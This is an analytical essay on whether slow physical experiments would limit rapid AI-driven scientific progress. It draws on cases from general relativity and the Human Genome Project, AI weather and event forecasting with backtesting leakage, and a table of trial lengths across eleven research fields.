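Freelance work is one test of how far AI's skills spread beyond programming and mathematics. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models.

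If a newer agent did many times better on the index, general ability might be carrying over to many kinds of work, or the improvement could come from targeted training. AI companies have spent heavily on examples from experts in particular jobs. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. The index measures finished work, not how much practice a model had with similar projects.

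If the improvement came quickly, Reed would struggle to explain it even by targeted training, because fixing one failure at a time should be slow. The projects do suit AI in one respect, since freelancers deliver them as files that a judge can immediately compare with a professional's work. An advertisement that looks excellent to the judge would count as a success on the index even if it sold nothing.

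Robots are a harder test of transfer, because moving a body has little in common with writing. Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks. This suggests that skills don't transfer easily with present methods, but it isn't evidence against the better learning method that Davidson expects.

Developers could also ask a general-purpose language model to control a simulated humanoid. If nobody had built the model specifically for robots, success would look more like transfer than a high score on freelance work would. Targeted training would still be possible, because simulated robots are cheap enough for a model to practise on millions of times. A simulator is also easier than the real world, since falling over does no damage and the floor behaves exactly as programmed.

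Davidson's reply depends on sample efficiency, which neither test would measure. A better test would give an AI a real robot of a kind it had never encountered in training and count the hours until the AI could do useful work with it. Patel says people learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm by remote control within hours.

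## Replacing experiments with thought and old data

A learner that gets more out of each attempt needs fewer attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that a good enough thinker can often skip the attempt.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that some waiting would remain and that, as Amdahl's law implies, very fast thinkers would spend most of their time waiting. But it argues that better thinking would also reduce the number and length of the experiments.

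### Six ways round a slow experiment

The table lists their suggestions, along with a condition that each one has to meet.

| Workaround | Condition |
|---|---|
| Think harder about old observations | The answer is already in them |
| Find a quicker test | It is as reliable as the slow one |
| Run many quick, weak tests at once | Their errors don't share a cause |
| Combine several tests in one | Someone can untangle the results |
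| Build faster instruments | Building them doesn't take longer than waiting |
| Prepare for every likely outcome | The true outcome is among them |

Combining many weak tests can produce a strong one. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of 25 such tests is right 98% of the time. But if all 25 use the same unsuitable cells, they can all be wrong for the same reason, and running a thousand more tests on those cells wouldn't help.

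Running tests at the same time can save rounds of waiting. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients is contaminated and a test takes a week. A researcher who tests half the ingredients, then half of those that could still be contaminated, and so on, needs ten weeks. But the researcher could instead give each ingredient a different ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one week, the researcher can read off the contaminated ingredient's number by writing 1 for each contaminated mixture and 0 for each clean one. This method fails on Trammell's combination lock, where a researcher can't learn anything about a dial from a trial until every dial to its left is correct.

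Preparing for every possible outcome works best when there are few of them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Covering both possibilities took only one extra clock, but a machine with ten independent unknowns, each with three possible answers, would have to work in 59,049 different cases.

Their most ambitious suggestion is a bacterium that makes all the drugs a researcher wants to test and takes instructions by radio. It would replace many slow orders to a laboratory with one, but someone would first have to develop it, presumably through slow experiments with bacteria.

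Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much waiting these workarounds would remove. Their case that it would be a lot rests mainly on history.

### Einstein, Mercury and the eclipse

Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that scientists took eight years to test it on new data, but that the wait didn't delay any real progress because careful thinkers could already tell from old data that the theory was right.

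The figure of eight years is correct only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, to the eclipse of 29 May 1919. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The starting date matters because the 1911 prediction was wrong. Einstein's figure was 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) recounts that in 1915 he realised the true deflection should be double that.

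Astronomers nearly caught Einstein's mistake. Heavy rain stopped an expedition to Brazil from observing the 1912 eclipse, according to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019). Attempts in Russia in August 1914, weeks after the First World War began, also failed. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020) points out that good photographs of either eclipse would have proved Einstein's prediction wrong. He found the missing half of the deflection himself in 1915, before anyone had measured the effect. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own version of the story does, though a successful expedition in 1912 would have revealed the problem three years earlier.

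Einstein tested general relativity against old data on Mercury's orbit. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts a little each century, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of that shift unexplained. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso found that a draft of general relativity accounted for only 18 arcseconds, whereas the final theory accounted for all 43 (Janssen and Renn, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, 2021). Einstein used almost the same method both times, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022). General relativity has no adjustable constant he could have tuned to get 43, so the match was strong evidence even though astronomers had known the number for decades.

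Einstein himself could have learned more from Mercury's orbit. He kept his draft theory for two more years after its prediction of the orbit was off by 25 arcseconds. He could have blamed the error on something else, such as unseen matter near the Sun, but a better reasoner might have become suspicious sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists didn't count general relativity's match with Mercury's orbit as a success because the data were older than the theory. They call the demand for new observations a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. But the demand also protects against chance matches, which can mislead even an honest machine. If one wrong theory in a thousand happens to match a known number, a system that tries a million wrong theories will find about a thousand matches, whereas Einstein tried only two theories. A careful reasoner can allow for the number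 of attempts, but then needs more data to be equally confident.

*The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) reports that several observatories also looked for the bending of starlight in photographs of past eclipses, but nobody confirmed the effect until 1919. The measurement requires comparing a sharp picture of stars close to the eclipsed Sun with a picture of the same stars at night, taken months earlier or later. People who photographed eclipses for other purposes had little reason to capture those stars sharply.

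New data could mislead as well. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) recounts that after the American eclipse of 1918, an astronomer reported that the measurements definitely ruled out Einstein's value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the 1919 photographs agreed "precisely" with the theory, which is too strong. According to *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), eclipses never tested general relativity very stringently, and some measurements missed its prediction despite fairly wide margins of error. Mercury's orbit was the better evidence, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right on the main point.

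They are less convincing about quicker tests. They suggest that a civilisation with spaceflight could have checked the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. But in 1915 nobody had a satellite or an accurate enough clock, and people took about four decades to build either. Faster thinkers might have needed far less time, but they would still have had to test their rockets.

### The Human Genome Project and space probes

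Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, which read out the sequence of human DNA, as an example of people finding bottlenecks and removing them. They say it finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. These figures are about right, since the project ran from 1990 to April 2003 and cost roughly $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

They also say that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, but the teams did most of the sequencing earlier, in the roughly 15 months before June 2000. That month they announced a draft covering some 90% of the genome. The teams spent much of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors.

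Several things sped up the work at about the same time. In 1998 a new kind of sequencing machine came on the market that needed much less attention from technicians. The same year, the company Celera announced that it would use hundreds of these machines to finish the genome in three years. The public project responded by buying the machines too, bringing its deadline forward to 2003 and concentrating its money on a few large centres. Celera also skipped much of the slow mapping that the public project did first. It broke the DNA into random fragments and used computers, with some help from the public project's data, to work out how they fitted together. Computation clearly replaced laboratory work here, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of money, machines and competition.

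The whole project ran only about 1.2 times faster than planned. Its fastest stretch is more impressive, but sequencing is unusually easy to speed up because laboratories can read millions of fragments at once and no fragment takes years to read.

The project also had a problem that researchers couldn't solve by thinking. About 8% of the genome is mostly long, repetitive stretches, and a short fragment from one repeat looks much like a fragment from another. Researchers completed those parts only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer pieces.

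When trials are expensive, as they are for space probes, engineers replace some of them with thought. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers release imperfect programs and fix them later, while probe designers check everything in advance and add general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. But engineers also spend years testing probe parts on the ground, and they can prepare only for conditions they can imagine. NASA's InSight lander carried a device that was supposed to hammer itself up to five metres into Mars. The soil clumped instead of closing around the device, so it had too little friction to dig, and the team gave up after nearly two years.

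### Fifty years of storms in an archive

More recently, old data has helped improve hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, describes an AI model that predicts a storm's path, strength and wind pattern. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That much progress would normally take meteorologists about ten years.

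The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The world has roughly 80 to 90 tropical storms a year, so observing that many new ones would take more than 50 years. The developers tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, so they could compare versions without waiting for another season. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute.

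The records also contained more information than experts had thought. DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength well from measurements on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, far coarser than usual, though forecasters had believed this required very detailed data about the storm's core. Scientists don't yet fully understand how the model does it. The result illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's point that old observations may already hold the answer.

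The model has also worked on new storms. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

This is possible for weather because the physics of the atmosphere is the same in every storm, and because the records include both the starting conditions and what happened next. People spent decades collecting those records with ships, aircraft and satellites, so the slow observation was done before the AI began to learn.

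### Forecasters who practise on the past

Political and economic events follow less stable rules than storms, yet AI has recently become much better at predicting them too. The forecasting site Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

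score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The middle column comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the true outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

| Season | Average score of the ten best bots | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
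|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to 0.26 in little more than a year, and the 0.26-point gap could be due to chance. But four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

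Forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve. If developers had learned only from live results, they could have made only a few rounds of improvements. Much of the progress came from better general-purpose language models, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but forecasting companies also test their bots on past events. They give a bot information from a past date, ask it about something that has happened since and score the answer immediately. Then they change its instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt, which no human forecaster can do.

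Researchers call this backtesting. Suppose it is December and a developer wants to know whether a forecasting bot should give more weight to opinion polls. A live test would require asking the bot about next year's elections and waiting for the results. In a backtest, the current bot and a version that gives polls more weight each get only information published by June, and predict the elections held between July and November. The developer can have results for hundreds of questions the same day.

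It is uncertain how much practice on past events contributed on Metaculus. The bot that won the summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, took its developer less than 150 hours to build, and it beat four well-funded start-ups. A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that such practice helps. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model released in July 2025 on 1,028 events from the following seven months. For each event, the model made forecasts on several dates before the outcome, each time searching only the news archived by then. On new questions from March to May 2026, its favoured outcome was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before this training.

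### When the answer leaks

A backtest doesn't measure a bot's forecasting skill if the bot can find out what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates one way this can happen with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040. Similarly, a bot asked in 2025 to predict whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could rule out a yes, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026.

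Web searches leak far more. Developers often tell a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date, but website owners update old pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filters on 393 questions that had already resolved. Despite the filter, at least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. In one case, a list of related stories beside a 2016 article about North Korean missiles included a report of the 2023 launch that the question was about.

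The leaks made a mediocre forecaster look excellent. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Their model scored 0.24 with clean pages and about 0.11 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. A developer who trusted the second score might spend months making a bot better at finding leaks.

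Researchers can prevent this by saving the evidence before the event. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four search services returned for 150 open questions. When they repeated the searches after the events, even with date filters on, the results made the outcome nearly obvious for up to 92% of the questions on the worst-affected service. With the saved evidence, every language model they tested was less accurate than the prediction markets. Later information couldn't leak into the Metaculus comparison, because the bots made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

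Research still helps when the evidence is clean. *Hindcast* (2026) replayed old prediction markets with a fixed archive of Reddit posts. Access to the archive improved the forecasts of eight of nine models, but it made forecasts worse where the posts contained only speculation.

Collecting evidence for later reuse still takes some time. Tao and colleagues collected theirs for two weeks, after which anyone could reuse it as often as they liked. A model's training data also has to exclude the events it practises forecasting. If that data runs up to last month, only the past month is usable, unless the developers keep a version with an earlier cutoff for practice. To practise forecasting ten years ahead, they would need a model trained on nothing from the past decade, which would rule out most of the text on today's internet. Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed long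 enough for anyone to test them rigorously over periods of years.

### When the answer isn't in the records

Many research questions are about what would happen if someone intervened, but even a perfect record of the past shows only what happened after the choices people actually made. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts thought they were still behind the best human forecasters on these.

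For years, records of women's health suggested that taking hormones after the menopause protected the heart. In 2002 a large American trial that randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo found slightly more heart disease among those who took a common combination of hormones. In the earlier records, women who chose hormones had tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. Researchers later reanalysed some of those records more carefully and got much closer to the trial's result. A better thinker might have done this before the trial, but these researchers already knew which answer was right.

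Side effects can also surprise people who reason well from what they know. In 2006 six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat immune diseases and leukaemia. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, yet all six men suffered organ failure within hours, though they survived. Scientists later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the protein the antibody attaches to, and developed a test on human cells in a dish that can detect the danger. So a quicker test was possible, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but nobody knew it was needed until the human trial went wrong.

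In physics, thought can produce several good theories without providing a way to choose between them. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism that predicts the particle now named after him. Physicists found the particle in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. Many also expected the collider to find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry, another elegant theory that agreed with existing measurements, but it has found none so far. Physicists had excellent arguments for both ideas and needed the collider to learn which one to believe.

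The cases where thought and old data were enough differ from the others in a few specific ways.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The records would look different if the idea were wrong | Mercury's orbit | Supersymmetry before the collider |
| The new case follows the same rules as the old ones | Hurricanes | An antibody tested on monkeys, then people |
| The records can separate causes from coincidences | Randomised trials from the past | Women who chose to take hormones |
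| The answer is hidden during practice | Saved search results | Searches repeated after the event |

AI companies are well placed to meet the first condition, because they have detailed records of their own training runs and can check a new theory of learning against them. The same-rules condition is harder to meet. Researchers could predict some properties of GPT-4 from small runs because it was a larger model of a familiar kind. A new kind of model is more like TGN1412, because nobody knows whether the old pattern holds until someone trains a large version.

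## How many research fields depend on slow experiments

Colliders, hormone trials and antibodies are memorable examples of slow feedback, but we can't tell from them how common it is. Someone would have to compare cycle times across many fields to find out, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The closest thing to a count of these fields is SciNet, a public database that divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. In *SciNET*, the Stanford economist Althoff (2026) adapted its format from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each job. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Accelerating the Possible*, SciNet lets researchers measure where AI is speeding up discovery and where bottlenecks remain.

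SciNet estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task, which is different from how long they wait for results. For example, sowing and measuring a plot of wheat might take 20 hours of work, but the wheat takes ten months to ripen.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) matched about 207,000 research sessions to SciNet's tasks. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that gathering data takes up 28.6% of scientists' research time but only about 12% of their sessions with Claude. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which include most physical tasks.

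If data gathering took as long as before and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 3.5 times. The real limit could be higher, because AI can gather some data online. It could also be lower, because the 28.6% share for data gathering leaves out the time that experiments run unattended.

The economists also modelled how much AI could increase research output. In statistics and computer science, output roughly doubled with today's AI and rose up to 15 or 16 times if AI took over every non-physical stage. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The economists call these results scenarios, not forecasts.

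### Eleven fields, from seconds to decades

The table gives a typical or well-documented trial in each of eleven fields.

| Field | One trial | Length | What sets the length | Many at once? | Can simulation replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking a proof in Lean | Seconds to a day | Computing | Yes | No need |
| AI software | Small experiment | Minutes to a day | Computing | Yes, with enough chips | Already on a computer |
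| Fusion | One pulse in an existing machine | Seconds | Heating and magnets | One per machine | Partly |
| Chips | Making the first chips of a new design | About 6 months | Steps in the factory | Yes | For much of the design |
| Agriculture | One crop of winter wheat | About 10 months | Growth and seasons | Yes, in many plots | Partly |
| Battery ageing | Charging and draining a battery until it wears out | Months to years | Chemical wear | Yes | Partly |
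| Medicine | Final trials of a psoriasis pill | 38 months | Recruitment and follow-up | Yes, with enough patients | Rarely |
| Particle physics | One run of the Large Hadron Collider | 3 to 4 years | Rarity of useful collisions | Collisions yes, colliders rarely | Only for known physics |
| Space missions | Flight to Pluto | 9.5 years | Distance | Yes, at great cost | The flight, but not the findings |
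| Social policy | Effect of a childhood move on adult earnings | About 20 years | Growing up | Yes | Poorly |
| Climate | Measuring a change in average climate | About 30 years | Weather varies from year to year | No, there is one Earth | Yes, but with uncertainty |

The length of an experiment depends partly on what we count as one trial. The Large Hadron Collider can produce about a billion collisions a second, but only around one in a billion makes a Higgs particle, so physicists need years of collisions. They also had to build the collider, which was approved in 1994, and they didn't announce the Higgs until 2012. In fusion, the European machine JET set its energy record in 2023 with a pulse that lasted about five seconds. To study much larger plasmas, physicists need ITER, which its member governments agreed to build in 2006 and which is due to start research in 2034 under its 2024 schedule.

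Several of the long trials have shortcuts. In 2019 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute showed that they could predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges with an average error of about 9%, although the batteries lasted from 150 to 2,300 charges. The next year, researchers used such predictions to search 224 ways of charging a battery quickly. They found good ones in 16 days, whereas testing every method until the batteries wore out would have taken over 500 days. But they first needed records of batteries that had worn out, and a battery with a different chemistry might need new records.

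Plant breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under lamps lit 22 hours a day, but they still need ordinary seasons to learn how much a new variety yields in a field. Climate scientists were able to test a prediction quickly because Mount Pinatubo happened to erupt in 1991. James Hansen's group at NASA predicted that the ash and gas would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius by late 1992, and temperatures fell by roughly that much.

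In social policy, early measures can miss benefits that appear years later. From 1994, the American experiment Moving to Opportunity gave some poor families, chosen by lottery, vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Early follow-ups found little effect on children's test scores or adults' earnings. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who had used a voucher to move before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties.

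The length of experiments also varies widely within a field. In *How long does it take to do an experiment?*, the ecologist Doherty-Bone (2013) told a school pupil that he gave crayfish a week to break down leaves and a month to change the food web of a pond. He contrasted these with an experiment on isolated patches of Amazon forest that had run for over 30 years. In I'm Scientist's *How long does one experiment take to complete?* (2018), another scientist described experiments that took a couple of hours, more than a week when they involved cells, and in one case six months. In I'm Scientist's *how long does it take to figure out a brand new experiment* (2022), a researcher who works in underground laboratories mentioned experiments of 10, 20 or even 50 years.

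Even fields with slow physical trials include some research that is done entirely on computers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results in 12 areas, including computational biology, chemistry and materials science. Its 93 tasks all use simulations, and the agents get between 4 and 72 hours for each, with a median of seven. This shows that some work in these areas can produce results within a day. It doesn't show how much of the work can, because the benchmark includes only work that a computer can reproduce.

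### What scientists say is holding them up

Scientists can also report where their own work gets stuck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

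*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that about 44% of survey respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter of all respondents said they were constrained by physical experiments or data collection. Even in the physical sciences and engineering, only about a third said this, so most researchers in those fields named something else.

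A growing backlog of ideas waiting to be tested means that tests are scarce, but each test may still be fast. Suppose a laboratory has one machine, which takes a day to test each idea. If AI raises the number of new ideas from 30 a month to 40, the backlog grows by ten a month. Another laboratory might be able to start every test immediately but need two years to finish each one. It would have no backlog, but it would be much worse placed to make rapid progress.

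The backlog may also contain many ideas that aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of these ideas, though he suspected many were worth considering. If AI also got better at choosing among them, a laboratory could make faster progress while its backlog kept growing.

The answers are self-reported. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. These scientists might have longer backlogs than their colleagues because AI gives them more ideas.

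Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work. For a biologist, checking a prediction may mean making a protein and testing it in a living system. Automation helps with only some of this testing. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

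Scientists are nevertheless optimistic about AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. But over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing. Faster reading and writing would speed up discovery somewhat even in a field where experiments take years, so their optimism is weak evidence that experiments will get shorter.

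### Counting fields and counting needed problems

The share of research fields with slow experiments can differ from the share of slow problems among those an intelligence explosion has to solve. If "slow" means that a trial takes more than a month, at most a dozen slow trials could run one after another in a year-long explosion. By that standard, eight of the eleven fields in the table are slow. If the limit were a year, chips, agriculture and some battery tests would count as fast, leaving five or six slow fields.

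Neither figure is an estimate for science as a whole, because several of the eleven fields were included because their experiments are famously slow. We could still learn little about AI research from a representative figure, since artificial intelligence and machine learning is only one of SciNet's 318 subfields and has about 1.2% of the world's researchers. Even if experiments were slow in all 317 other subfields, or 99.7% of the total, AI researchers could still test their ideas within hours.

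The next table applies the one-month limit to different readings of "relevant problem". It splits the AI-research reading by whether progress requires new chips.

| What the research has to achieve | Fields involved | Slow fields |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI researchers, on existing chips | AI software and mathematics | 0 of 2 |
| Better AI researchers, with new chips | AI software, mathematics and chips | 1 of 3 |
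| Superhuman ability in every field | All eleven | 8 of 11 |
| Changes to the physical world | All except AI software and mathematics | 8 of 9 |

The zero in the top row depends on counting small experiments as the trials. If each improvement also needed a full training run of three months or more, AI software would count as a slow field and the result would be one in two. That would change the answer more than adding any number of slow fields elsewhere in science.

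Eight out of eleven is probably too pessimistic a count for judging whether AI could reach superhuman ability in every field. The table shows how long researchers wait for a new result, but an AI system could learn a great deal about batteries from old test records. As in biology, slow trials would limit its skill only if it had to learn mainly from new trials of its own.

The physical-world row also combines very different goals, such as making longer-lasting batteries and learning what lies beneath Pluto's ice. Battery research doesn't need a mission to Pluto and can't replace one. The longest chain of serial steps toward each goal limits how quickly it can be reached, however many other fields are fast.

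AI companies could measure such chains in their own research. Their computers already record when each experiment starts and finishes. Researchers would also need to note which earlier results they had waited for, and whether a smaller or quicker experiment would have led them to the same decision. With these records for a few successive models, a company could calculate how much of the time between models it spent waiting for experiments it could neither shorten nor run in parallel.
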